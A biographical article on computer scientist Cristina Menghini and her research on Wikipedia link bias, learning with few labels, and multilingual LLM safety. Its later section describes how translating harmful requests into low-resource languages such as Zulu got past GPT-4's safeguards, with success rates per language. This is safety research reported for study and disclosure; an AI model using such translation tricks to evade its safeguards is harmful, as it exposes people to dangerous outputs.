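# Cristina Menghini: research career from Sapienza and Brown University to Scale AI

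## Training in Rome and research on Wikipedia's links, 2012–2021

Cristina Menghini is a computer scientist who studied in Rome, did postdoctoral research at Brown University on learning from few labels, and then worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Menghini's best-known papers are about the safety of large language models. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), written with Zheng Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, showed that translating a harmful request into a language with little online text could get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. Menghini also wrote *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) with eight colleagues. According to the co-author Manasi Sharma, Menghini is one of six lead authors of the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how far AI can automate remote work.

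A few terms recur in that work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Safety training teaches such a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

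Menghini's doctoral research examined the links between Wikipedia articles and whether they keep readers on one side of a controversy.

### Sapienza, EPFL and the doctorate

Menghini earned a bachelor's degree in statistics, economics and finance (2012–2015) and a master's in data science (2015–2017) at Sapienza University of Rome. According to Menghini's CV from the doctoral years, the bachelor's dissertation used a statistical model to measure how equitable the Italian education system is. Menghini spent the second year of the master's on exchange at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and worked on a project about data-driven education in the lab of Robert West, who had studied how people find their way through Wikipedia. Menghini's first publication, written with West and Jessica Dehler-Zufferey and presented in 2018, was about compiling questions into balanced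 quizzes on a set of documents.

Menghini began a doctorate at Sapienza in November 2017, with Aris Anagnostopoulos as adviser and Stefano Leonardi as co-adviser. For much of 2018, Menghini also worked as a data scientist for the Italian government's Digital Transformation Team. Menghini first came to Brown as a visiting doctoral student to work with the computer scientists Eli Upfal and Matteo Riondato. Menghini defended the thesis in Rome in July 2021.

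Menghini has published few personal statements. In one, a profile on the Sapienza University of Rome website from the second year of the doctorate, Menghini described Wikipedia as "crucial for thinking about education in a new way" and continued, "I see in education the radix for a good society". The profile explains the choice of subject better than the papers, which cite Wikipedia's reliability and the size of its readership.

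### Why links are harder to check than text

In *WikiNetBias* (2019), a talk proposal for WikiConference North America, Menghini and Upfal described structural bias, a tendency of a network's links to keep readers on one side of a topic. Slanted wording is visible to anyone who reads an article, and Wikipedia's review process is good at catching it. But even when every article on a topic is neutral and has a reasonable set of links, the network as a whole may seldom lead readers from one side to the other. An editor reviewing a single page cannot see this because it depends on links across many articles.

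In a short conference paper of the same year, *Wikipedia Polarization and Its Effects on Navigation Paths*, Menghini, Anagnostopoulos and Upfal asked whether the shape of such a network biases the paths readers take. They circulated a full study in 2020 and published the final version at the IEEE Big Data conference in 2021 as *How Inclusive Are Wikipedia's Hyperlinks in Articles Covering Polarizing Topics?* The work became the core of Menghini's thesis, *How Network Topology Affects the Exposure to Diverse Content*.

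### Six topics and a simulated reader

*Wikipedia's Network Bias on Controversial Topics* (Menghini, Anagnostopoulos and Upfal, 2020) covers abortion, cannabis, guns, United States politics, religion and sociology. For each topic, the researchers picked by hand the Wikipedia categories that represented each side, such as the anti-abortion movement and the abortion rights movement. They then collected every page in those categories and their subcategories, and gave each page the label of its category. Pages that fell on both sides counted as neutral. They also kept all pages one link away from the collected ones, since a reader may pass through a neutral page on the way from one side to the other.

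Because this procedure ignores the links, it cannot build the result into the data. But the label records where editors filed a page, not what the page argues. An article about a Democratic senator counts as Democratic whatever its content. Some of the pairs are also odd. For religion the two sides were Islam and Judaism, and for sociology they were collectivism and individualism. It isn't obvious that a reader of one needs the other to get a balanced view. The paper's stated main limitation is its handmade list of categories.

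To model readers, they used Wikipedia's published counts of how often people clicked from one page to another in August 2019. Suppose people on page A went on to page B 300 times and to page C 200 times, and ended their visit 500 times. A simulated reader on A then moves to B with probability 0.3, moves to C with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.5. They started simulated readers on pages in proportion to how many people arrived there from search engines and other outside sites, and followed them for up to 15 clicks. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present position, so a simulated reader who has just read five articles against gun control is no more likely to pick a sixth than any other simulated reader on the same page.

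The measure changed between versions. In the thesis, Menghini uses exposure to diverse information, meaning how much a reader encounters the different aspects of a topic over an entire session rather than one click ahead. The 2020 draft compared the probability of moving from side A to side B with the probability of moving from B to A, and defined bias as one minus the smaller probability divided by the larger. If readers on side A have a 20% chance of reaching B, and readers on B have a 5% chance of reaching A, the bias is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. If both chances are 20%, the bias is zero.

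The draft's measure is also zero if both chances are 1%, because it measures lopsidedness and not isolation. The authors chose this deliberately, on the grounds that Wikipedia's topics form tight clusters anyway. But a topic whose two camps almost never link to each other would count as unbiased as long as links were equally rare in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about readers trapped on one side. Exposure over a whole session reflects that worry more closely.

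Unequal group sizes also distorted the measure. If one side has ten times as many pages as the other, and pages on both sides link without favouritism, the larger side will receive about ten times as many links. The ratio will then be about 0.1, and the measure will show a bias of 0.9. In the cannabis network, the activist side had 243 pages and the prohibition side had 48. To account for this, the authors computed the same measure on random graphs in which every page kept its number of incoming and outgoing links but the links went to random places. Only a difference from this baseline counts as evidence about how editors place links.

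### What the study found

Menghini concludes in the thesis that Wikipedia's links often encourage readers to stay in a "knowledge bubble" instead of exploring related aspects of the topic. In the 2020 draft, bias measured with real click data was higher than the baselines for four of the six topics, all but cannabis and sociology. It typically fell over the first few clicks and rose again after six or seven. Menghini and colleagues attribute this to readers entering through popular, central pages with varied links, then drifting to peripheral pages that link mostly to their own side. On abortion, simulated readers on the random graph were certain to have reached the other side after 5 clicks. Readers following real click patterns needed 8 if they started among the abortion rights pages and 10 if they started among the anti-abortion ones.

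The authors also joined the politics network to other networks to see which camps connect. They scored the balance of traffic between two groups of pages from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal traffic in both directions. Democratic pages scored 0.82 with gun control pages and 0.37 with gun rights pages. Republican pages had a smaller gap, scoring 0.49 with gun control and 0.60 with gun rights.

I would trust the general finding more than the claims about which side readers leave more easily. According to the draft, a reader of cannabis activism is more than four times as likely to reach prohibition as a reader of prohibition is to reach activism. Yet in its description of the data, 17% of links from the prohibition side cross over, compared with only about 1% from the activist side. Averaging over pages and counting links can give different answers, but this is a large reversal. The abortion figures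 above also contradict the draft's conclusion that readers leave conservative bubbles in fewer clicks than progressive ones.

Click data also doesn't distinguish readers who stay on one side because the links lead there from those who stay because they prefer to read that side, and the paper acknowledges that confirmation bias plays a part. The public counts don't show individual sessions either. The paper cites later work finding that only half of readers go on after their first page, so the results for an eighth or tenth click concern very few people.

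### RePBubLik: choosing which links to add

Adding links is the natural remedy when existing ones trap readers, but an editor has time for only a few. In *RePBubLik*, Haddadan, Menghini, Riondato and Upfal (2021) work out which ones to add. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining.

The paper colours each page on a topic red or blue, with one colour for each opinion. The "bubble radius" of a page is the expected number of clicks a random reader makes from it before reaching a page of the other colour or the cap on session length. With a cap of 10, if half of readers cross after 2 clicks and the other half never do, the page's radius is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Pages with a radius of at least half the cap are "parochial", and the structural bias of the network, which RePBubLik lowers, is the sum of the radii of its parochial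 pages. Unlike the measure in the 2020 draft, this sum detects isolation even when it is mutual.

Finding the smallest set of links that would leave no parochial pages is computationally intractable, and so is finding a close approximation. Menghini and her co-authors therefore fix a budget of *k* links and try to reduce the average radius of the parochial pages of one colour as much as possible. A new link lowers the radius of the page that carries it. If the page in the example gets a link to the other side that readers follow 10% of the time, its radius falls by at least (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.5. The link also lowers the radius of every page upstream, because readers who start there may pass through the page with the new link. The best place for a new link is therefore a parochial page that readers can reach in a few clicks from many other parochial pages of the same colour.

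RePBubLik scores each candidate page by multiplying this kind of centrality by the probability that a reader would follow the new link. It adds a link from the highest-scoring page to any page of the opposite colour, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the budget runs out. This greedy selection works because the returns diminish, meaning that two links together never achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

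RePBubLik guarantees a constant-factor approximation. The best possible set of *k* links reduces the bias by at most (4γ + 1)(1 + 1/e) times as much as the set RePBubLik finds, where γ reflects how often readers return to a page before crossing over. The smallest possible γ is 1, which gives a factor of about 6.8. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least about 15% of the best possible reduction when γ is 1, and the guaranteed share is lower when readers return more often. This is a worst-case bound, so it gives little indication of how the algorithm performs on typical networks.

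The experiments tested RePBubLik+, a faster variant that has no guarantee, on eight networks: four Wikipedia topics, three pairs of book categories from Amazon, and a set of American political blogs. RePBubLik+ calculates the centralities once and then penalises pages that have already received a link. On most of the networks it cut the bias with fewer links than the alternatives, and it often left no parochial pages at all. Choosing parochial pages at random did about as well when many links could be added. On the blogs, picking at random among the most central pages did better than RePBubLik+. A standard link recommender based on similarity barely helped and sometimes made the bias worse, as might be expected, since similar pages tend to be on the same side.

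I find the algorithm's freedom to choose any target its least convincing feature. It assumes that the chance of a click depends on the page carrying the link and not on where the link goes. But editors need links that belong in the article, and readers ignore irrelevant ones. The experiments assign click probabilities to the new links by formula, so they don't test that assumption. A 2022 journal article by the same four authors extended the approach to swapping the weights of links, as the thesis had done.

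### Fair subgraphs and a drifting hashtag

The last part of the thesis concerns recommendations. A standard way to find a group of closely related items in a network is to look for the densest subgraph, the set of nodes with the most links per node, but this set may consist almost entirely of one kind of item. In *Principal Fairness* (2019), Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti, Menghini and colleagues looked for dense sets that represent the different kinds fairly. Their method projects the data onto a "fair" subspace to remove the bias before the search begins. They proved that getting within a factor better than 2 of the optimum is NP-hard if the small set expansion hypothesis, an unproved but widely used assumption, is true. They also gave an efficient algorithm that achieves the factor of 2. The bibliography dblp lists a conference version from 2020, a longer journal article from 2025, and a 2021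 paper by Menghini and others on fair clustering. *Fairness-Aware Dense Subgraph Discovery* (2024) criticises earlier methods in this area as a group for using rigid fairness criteria and for making it hard to see how much density a user gives up for a given amount of fairness.

After the doctorate, Menghini returned to polarized topics in a study of Twitter with colleagues at Brown. *The Drift of #MyBodyMyChoice Discourse on Twitter* (Menghini, Uhr and colleagues, 2022) examined about 280,000 English tweets and found that a hashtag created for abortion rights had drifted towards opposition to Covid-19 measures, which in some months accounted for up to 75% of its use. About 91% of users tweeted about only one of the two subjects, and the study found no sign that anyone had organised the takeover.

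## Brown University: learning with few labels, 2021–2024

Menghini stayed at Brown after the doctorate, but it is unclear what post Menghini held for the first two years. Menghini's home page lists a position as a postdoctoral research associate at Brown's Data Science Institute from September 2023, but no post between the thesis defence in July 2021 and that date. *TAGLETS* (Piriyakulkij, Menghini and colleagues, November 2021) lists Menghini under Brown's Department of Computer Science, without a job title. This is weak evidence of employment, because Menghini had also given a Brown affiliation in the 2019 proposal to WikiConference North America, while still a doctoral student in Rome.

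The funding suggests continuous work on one project. *TAGLETS*, *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) and *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (Menghini, Delworth and Bach, 2023) all acknowledge an agreement with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Menghini therefore probably held an earlier research post in the computer science department, but its title and dates are unknown. The end of the Brown period is also unclear. The news on the home page stops in September 2023, but *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, March 2024) still gives the Data Science Institute as Menghini's affiliation.

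### Stephen Bach's group and the shortage of labels

All four these papers came from BATS ("Bach's Awesome Team of Students"), the group of Stephen Bach, who joined Brown in 2018. On the group's home page, Bach describes its aim as reducing the effort people need to get computers to do what they want, especially people in technical fields outside computer science. His publication list has six papers with Menghini from 2022 to 2024, two of them on languages with little online text.

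The problem they share is that most machine learning needs labelled data, examples that someone has already marked with the right answer. Brown CS News' *Stephen Bach Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor* (2018) illustrates this with a hospital that wants to know which surgical technique works best. The evidence is in doctors' free-text notes, and a model could extract it only after people with medical knowledge had labelled a great many notes by hand. Bach's earlier system, Snorkel, lets an expert write roughly ten rules that label the data automatically, then estimates statistically which rules to trust.

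In her papers with Bach, Menghini looks for substitutes for labels. One is the pseudolabel, a label guessed by a model and then used as training data. Another is zero-shot learning, in which a model uses descriptions of classes to recognise them without having seen labelled examples.

### TAGLETS: borrowing labels from other tasks

Someone who needs a classifier for an unusual task may have only a few labelled images, but other people have labelled millions for other purposes. TAGLETS, which Menghini presented at the MLSys conference in August 2022, automatically finds the ones that are useful for the task.

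TAGLETS uses ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues attached the images of ImageNet-21k, a very large labelled collection, to the matching concepts. For each class in the new task, TAGLETS looks up the *N* closest concepts and takes *K* images from each. For the class "plastic", the closest concepts are cling film, plastic bag and cellophane. The search compares concepts, not images, so it stays fast however large the collection grows. If a class is missing from the graph, a user can add it by hand. The researchers did this for a brand of oat yoghurt by linking it to "yoghurt", "carton" and "oat milk".

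TAGLETS then trains four classifiers, or "modules", in different ways:

- The transfer module trains on the borrowed images first and on the task's own labelled images afterwards.
- The multi-task module trains on both sets at once.
- The FixMatch module also uses unlabelled images from the task. It gives them pseudolabels when it is confident enough, and learns to give the same answer for altered versions of an image.
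- The zero-shot module uses no labelled images from the task. It predicts what a class looks like from its place in the graph.

Each module gives every unlabelled image a set of probabilities, one per class. TAGLETS averages the four sets, treats the result as a pseudolabel, and trains a single final model on these pseudolabels and the few real labels, a step known as distillation. The final model is on average 0.22 percentage points less accurate than all four modules run together, but it is small enough to deploy.

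The researchers tested TAGLETS on recognising materials, groceries, product photos and clip art. With one labelled image per class, it was on average 11.9 points more accurate than fine-tuning BigTransfer, a strong pretrained network, and 11.5 points more accurate than the best semi-supervised method. With five images per class, the leads shrank to about 2 points, and with 20 they disappeared. The methods it was compared with started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet-21k, so the advantage doesn't come from access to more labelled pictures.

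"One labelled image per class" may understate the labelled data available, though, since ImageNet-21k can contain many labelled images of the same class. The researchers tested how much this mattered by deleting each target class and its subtypes from the collection, and most of the benefit remained when the borrowed images showed only related things. With a network pretrained on a smaller dataset, accuracy on product photos with one label per class fell only from 67.6% to 65.3%. When they also deleted the parent category and everything under it, accuracy fell to 57.3%, still well above the 47.4% of the best alternative using the same network.

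### A limit on zero-shot learning

Menghini was joint first author, with Alessio Mazzetto, of the 2022 paper on the theory of zero-shot learning with attributes. An attribute is a property that an item either has or lacks, such as having a tail. A system first learns to detect attributes from labelled classes. It then has to recognise new classes using a class-attribute matrix *A*, in which the entry *A*(*j*, *i*) is the probability that an item of class *j* has attribute *i*. If 90% of lion images show a tail, the entry for lions and tails is 0.9.

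Such a system can fail because its attribute detectors work badly on the new classes or because the matrix may not contain enough information to tell the classes apart. The error from bad detectors can be arbitrarily large, and it cannot be bounded without labels for the new classes. Mazzetto and colleagues therefore assume perfect detectors and ask how much error the matrix alone makes unavoidable. Earlier theory by Romera-Paredes and Torr had covered only the extremes, where learning is either trivial or can fail completely.

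The difficulty is that the matrix gives the frequency of each attribute separately and not how attributes occur together. Many distributions of items can fit the same matrix. For each distribution there is a best possible rule for turning attributes into classes, and the error of that rule is the Bayes error. The bound *Q* is the largest Bayes error over all the distributions that fit the matrix:

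*Q* = max over distributions *p* that fit *A* of (min over rules *g* of the error of *g* on *p*)

The paper's example has two equally common classes and two attributes, and every entry of the matrix is 1/2. The two distributions below both fit this example. Each number is the share of all items that belong to the class and have that combination of attributes.

| Attributes present | Easy case: class 1 | Easy case: class 2 | Hard case: class 1 | Hard case: class 2 |
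|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both cases, half the items of each class have the first attribute and half have the second, as the matrix requires. In the easy case, an item with exactly one attribute belongs to class 2 and any other item belongs to class 1, so the best error is 0. In the hard case, the two classes look identical, so no rule can have an error below 1/2. Since *Q* takes the worst case, it is 1/2 for this matrix.

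#### Computing the bound

A linear program finds *Q*. This is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear, and for which standard solvers exist. It has a variable *q*(*v*, *j*) for the share of items that have attribute combination *v* and belong to class *j*, like the cells of the table above. The best rule assigns each combination to its most common class, so it is right for a share of items equal to the largest *q*(*v*, *j*) in each row, added up over the rows. The program introduces a variable λ(*v*) for each of these largest values and minimises their sum, subject to three conditions:

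- For every class *j* and attribute *i*, the items of class *j* that have attribute *i* make up a fraction *A*(*j*, *i*) of the class.
- Each of the *k* classes makes up 1/*k* of all items.
- λ(*v*) is at least as large as every *q*(*v*, *j*) in its row, and no share is negative.

The minimum is 1 − *Q*. The row maxima add up to 1 in the easy case above and to 1/2, the smallest possible sum, in the hard case. A user who knows the real class proportions can put them into the second condition instead of assuming that the classes are equally common.

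With only two classes there is no need for the program. If the classes have attribute *i* with probabilities α(*i*) and β(*i*), then

*Q* = ½ (1 − max over *i* of |α(*i*) − β(*i*)|)

Suppose 90% of one class and 20% of the other have stripes, and no other attribute separates them by as much. Then *Q* is ½ (1 − 0.7) = 0.15. Deciding by stripes alone achieves this, because it misjudges 10% of one class and 20% of the other. Adding attributes with smaller gaps, however many, doesn't improve what a method can guarantee, because they might be correlated in an unhelpful way.

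#### Why the bound is tight

Mazzetto and colleagues prove that there is always a randomised rule, one that chooses between classes with set probabilities, whose expected error is at most *Q* on every distribution that fits the matrix. A real system, which must choose its rule using only the matrix, therefore need not have a worst-case expected error higher than *Q*, even though *Q* is defined using the best rule for a distribution that is already known.

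The reason is the same as in von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games. The expected error is linear in both the rule's probabilities and the distribution, so it makes no difference who moves first. In the example, the rule is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time in both the easy and hard cases.

#### Tests and limits

The researchers compared the bound *Q* with the errors of existing zero-shot methods on four standard image datasets, using up to 15 attributes. Real errors were often far above the bound, probably because the attribute detectors didn't carry over well to new classes. But on the two datasets of birds and scenes, errors roughly followed the bound as the number of attributes grew. The researchers also generated artificial data from the worst-case distribution, with no change between training and testing, and the methods' errors came close to the bound. This result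 is more a check on the theory than evidence about real images, which may not resemble the worst case.

The two-class formula may be more useful in practice because it scores every pair of classes before anyone has collected images of them. On a dataset of everyday objects, the high-scoring pairs fell into groups such as animals and means of transport, and two of the tested methods made many of their errors within those groups. These methods also confused some pairs that didn't score high.

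Perfect detectors are a strong assumption, and without them a low *Q* does not guarantee a low error. The full program also requires a lot of computation, because *n* attributes can combine in 2ⁿ ways. With 15 attributes there are 32,768 combinations for each class, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. For larger problems, the paper offers an approximation built from the two-class formula.

### Training CLIP on its own guesses

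By 2023 the group was working with vision-language models, which place images and text in one space so that they can be matched. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a forest", and picking the closest. It needs no training on the task but does poorly on specialised images such as satellite photos.

Prompt tuning is a way to improve CLIP that takes little computation. Researchers add a short series of numerical vectors to the model's input and adjust only those, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The vectors work like a prompt but don't have to be readable. Training them normally takes labelled images, but in *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP*, on which Menghini is first author, the labels come largely from CLIP's own guesses.

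Pseudolabelling usually requires some labelled data to train the model that predicts the labels. CLIP can predict them without this training, so Menghini and colleagues could use one method in three settings that researchers had treated separately. In semi-supervised learning, there were two labelled images per class and many unlabelled ones. In unsupervised learning, there were no labels. In transductive zero-shot learning, about 62% of the classes had labelled images and the rest had only unlabelled ones. The training objective in all three settings is a weighted sum of the errors on real labels and on pseudolabels, and only the weights change.

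The usual way to choose pseudolabels is to keep every prediction above a confidence threshold. This fails with CLIP because its confidence scores are unreliable and its predictions are skewed towards some classes. Following earlier work, the researchers instead took the *K* images that best matched each class, and compared three ways of using them. The simplest trains once on 16 pseudolabels per class. The second repeats this ten times, using the improved prompt to choose better pseudolabels each round. The third, GRIP, also increases the number of pseudolabels each round, from a tenth of the unlabelled images to all of them. GRIP starts each round with a fresh prompt so that early mistakes don't build up.

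GRIP did best overall. The researchers added the vectors to the text, the image or both. Across these prompt types, they report an average improvement over CLIP of 19.5 points in semi-supervised learning, 15.2 in unsupervised learning and 28.4 in transductive zero-shot learning. The gains were uneven, as the results for text prompts show. All figures are percentages, and those in the last two columns are harmonic means of the accuracy on classes with and without labels.

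| Task | CLIP | GRIP, no labels | GRIP, two labels per class | CLIP, some classes labelled | GRIP, some classes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 63.7 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 63.4 | 86.3 |
| Aerial scenes | 54.5 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 54.5 | 81.1 |
| Aircraft models | 17.6 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 25.1 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 20.8 | 74.1 |
| Satellite land use | 32.9 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 30.5 | 92.3 |
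| Textures | 43.2 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 43.5 | 65.3 |

In the setting without labels, handwritten digits account for nearly half of the total gain. On aircraft, where CLIP's predictions were least accurate, GRIP slightly reduced its accuracy in two of the three settings. The paper warns that bad initial pseudolabels could cause this but reports no "relevant failure" even on aircraft, which understates a fall of 2.4 points. More impressively, with two labels per class, GRIP's text prompts were on average 9.6 points more accurate than those from ordinary prompt tuning, which were trained on the labels alone.

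The number of pseudolabels mattered more than their accuracy. By the last round, the method that kept to 16 pseudolabels per class had more accurate ones than GRIP, but GRIP usually produced the better classifier.

#### The "Robin Hood effect"

Training on pseudolabels often makes a model better at classes it already recognises well and worse at the others, a pattern researchers call the Matthew effect. GRIP instead raised accuracy on the classes where CLIP was weak, while accuracy stayed level or fell a little where CLIP was strong. Menghini and colleagues named this the "Robin Hood effect".

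They traced it to two causes. The first is taking the same number of CLIP's pseudolabels for every class. When they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image representations, confidence-based pseudolabels gave about the same overall accuracy but produced the Matthew effect. The second is prompt tuning itself. Without labels, GRIP's prompts raised the weak classes by 22.9 points on average and lowered the strong ones by 0.3. The simple classifier, trained with the same strategy, raised the weak classes by 14.4 points and lowered the strong ones by 9.4.

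Assigning each class the same number of pseudolabels also creates the method's main weakness. In its last round, GRIP divides all the unlabelled images evenly between the classes. If there are 1,000 images and ten classes, each class gets 100 pseudolabels, so a class with only 20 real images gets at least 80 wrong ones. The authors acknowledge that GRIP assumes classes of equal size, and that training ten times takes extra computation. Anyone using GRIP on data with rare classes would probably need to stop it early.

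### Which descriptions CLIP responds to

Prompt tuning shows that CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt, but the learned vectors don't explain why. Other researchers had tried improving prompts by adding visual details such as shape, assuming that CLIP matches pictures to descriptions of their appearance. Adding random words helped about as much, which cast doubt on that assumption. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues searched for the descriptions that work best and examined their content.

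Their method, EX2, prompts a language model, Mistral-7B, with 25 questions about each class. It scores each answer by how closely a vision-language model matches it to real images of the class, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps the text readable. The researchers ran this for seven vision-language models on six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the vision-language model classified images more accurately with the resulting descriptions than with a standard set of 80 generic prompts, and the researchers analysed only those 33.

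Much of the text contained no information about the class. The researchers called such descriptions spurious, for example "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. In 26 of the 33 cases, spurious descriptions produced nearly all of the improvement or contributed considerably to it. Even the informative descriptions often gave non-visual facts, such as that a bird is North American, instead of describing appearance. Non-visual information was dominant or important in 15 of the 19 cases where informative descriptions helped by themselves. For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions were spurious, and 64% of the others were non-visual.

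The models also differed from one another. For flowers, CLIP's descriptions more often gave the plant's family and size, while those for ALIGN, a similar model from Google, gave its parts and colour. Each model classified flowers and birds better with its own descriptions than with the other's. With SigLIP, another of the seven, training turned a factual answer about Chihuahuas into a story about a pet called Huey who had died. Adding "Click to enlarge" to an ordinary prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%, but didn't help CLIP. The researchers suggest that SigLIP may have learned to respond to the phrase from training captions that software had read off images, though they couldn't check because the training data isn't public.

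EX2's scoring probably encourages some of this, because it rewards a description for being close to images of its own class and doesn't penalise it for being just as close to images of other classes. Text that merely resembles a web caption can therefore score well. The accuracy tests are better evidence, because in them a description has to help tell classes apart. ChatGPT sorted the descriptions, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgement 86% of the time on whether a description was informative and 88% on whether it was visual. Those error rates could shift the exact percentages, but they are too small to explain cases such as SigLIP on aircraft, where only about 5% of the descriptions were informative.

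## Low-resource languages and the turn to safety, 2023–2024

In autumn 2023 Menghini, by then a postdoctoral researcher at Brown, began studying how scarce data affects AI safety. The research asked whether a model's safeguards still work in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training language models. On the home page, Menghini called the result "another good reason why we shouldn't leave low-resource languages behind". Menghini also states the aim of the research there as "developing versatile and responsible AI systems". Menghini uses "versatile" to mean able to adapt to new tasks, which describes the work on few labels, and "responsible" to mean ethical and safe to deploy.

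### Testing GPT-4 in twelve languages

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Zheng-Xin Yong, a doctoral student at Brown, was the paper's first author and Menghini its second. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful English instructions in the AdvBench benchmark into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. They added no jailbreak prompt, so only the language changed.

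They used an existing classification to sort the languages into three groups by how much data each language has. The low-resource group in that classification makes up about 94% of the world's languages and has about 1.2 billion speakers.

People then judged the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one usable step towards it. If GPT-4 replied that it did not understand the language, that counted as a refusal. Nonsense, misreadings and harmless descriptions counted as unclear. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model ends up answering. All figures below are percentages.

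| Language | Data available | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | Mid | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | Mid | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian | Mid | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Hindi | High | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
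| Arabic | High | 3.7 | 93.9 | 2.5 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Italian | High | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | High | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of 79% combines the four low-resource languages. A request counts as answered if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of them, since an attacker could try each language in turn. If Zulu worked for half the requests and Scots Gaelic for the other half, each language would have a success rate of 50%, but the combined rate would be 100%. In the study the successes overlapped considerably, so the combined rate was well below the sum of the four individual rates. The same calculation gives 22% for the mid-resource languages and 11% for the high-resource ones.

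Individual low-resource languages succeeded 35% of the time on average, compared with 8% for mid-resource languages and 3% for high-resource languages other than English, so the gap doesn't depend on combining languages. But the combined rate of 79% makes translation look stronger against other jailbreaks than it was, because it allowed four attempts per request. AIM, the most popular jailbreak prompt of the time, succeeded 56% of the time with one attempt. The fairer comparison is with Zulu alone, which succeeded 53% of the time.

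The low attack success rates for Hmong and Guarani don't indicate better safeguards. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English.

### The explanation and its limits

The authors attribute the gap to unequal safety training. Developers had concentrated their safety data and testing on English and a few other widely used languages, but the models had picked up some ability in many more. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when a model is capable in an area its safety training doesn't cover.

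They argue from this that the neglect of low-resource languages now affects everyone. It used to mean mainly that speakers of those languages got worse technology. Now those speakers also get weaker safeguards, and anyone else can exploit the same weakness through a translation service. Google's service covered 77 low-resource languages at the time and cost two cents per thousand characters.

The argument about speakers of low-resource languages seems stronger than the one about attackers. The AIM jailbreak already worked on GPT-4 in English more than half the time, and the authors found its answers more detailed and technical than those obtained through translation, so a determined attacker gained little from translating prompts into Zulu. But a Zulu speaker could get unsafe answers without trying to jailbreak the model. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023),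 a separate study from the same month, treats this unintentional exposure as a distinct risk and found that the average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as the languages became lower-resource. *All Languages Matter* (2023), also from that month, compared four widely used models and found that safety training in English carried over only partly to other languages.

Menghini and her co-authors acknowledge that they show how the attack works, but not why. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so they could not check whether missing safety data was the cause. Later work complicates that explanation. For *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers trained a model on the same safety data translated into different languages. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful, but training in low-resource ones brought little or no improvement. More safety data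 may therefore not help much if the underlying model barely knows the language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to how a model acts on a request rather than how it represents one. That study covers 23 languages but only three fairly small open models, and frontier models may work differently.

The measurements are also limited to one version of one model. Google Translate may have garbled some requests, and the authors did not investigate how many of the unclear answers came from bad translation. They do not report how many people judged the more than 6,000 translated answers or how often the judges agreed. An answer needed only one relevant step to count as harmful. One of the paper's examples of a success is an answer recommending a VPN to avoid government censorship, which many people wouldn't call harmful. These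 choices make the 79% a poor estimate of the real danger GPT-4 posed, but they don't explain the difference between languages, because the same rules applied to Italian and Zulu.

### Disclosure and reception

Menghini and her co-authors told OpenAI about the weakness before they published. They argued that publishing it in full was justified because the attack was so simple that others would find it anyway. ITPro asked OpenAI for comment for its article *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*, which led with explosives and Scots Gaelic, but had received none when the article appeared.

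The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at the NeurIPS conference in December 2023. The workshop received 121 submissions, according to Brown CS's *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language* (2024). In the same notice, the three authors called the result a "powerful call to action for the AI safety field to become more multilingual". They also gave 79% as the chance of success from translating a request into "a low-resource language", which is an overstatement because no single language came close to that figure.

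### How far refusals hold in 2026

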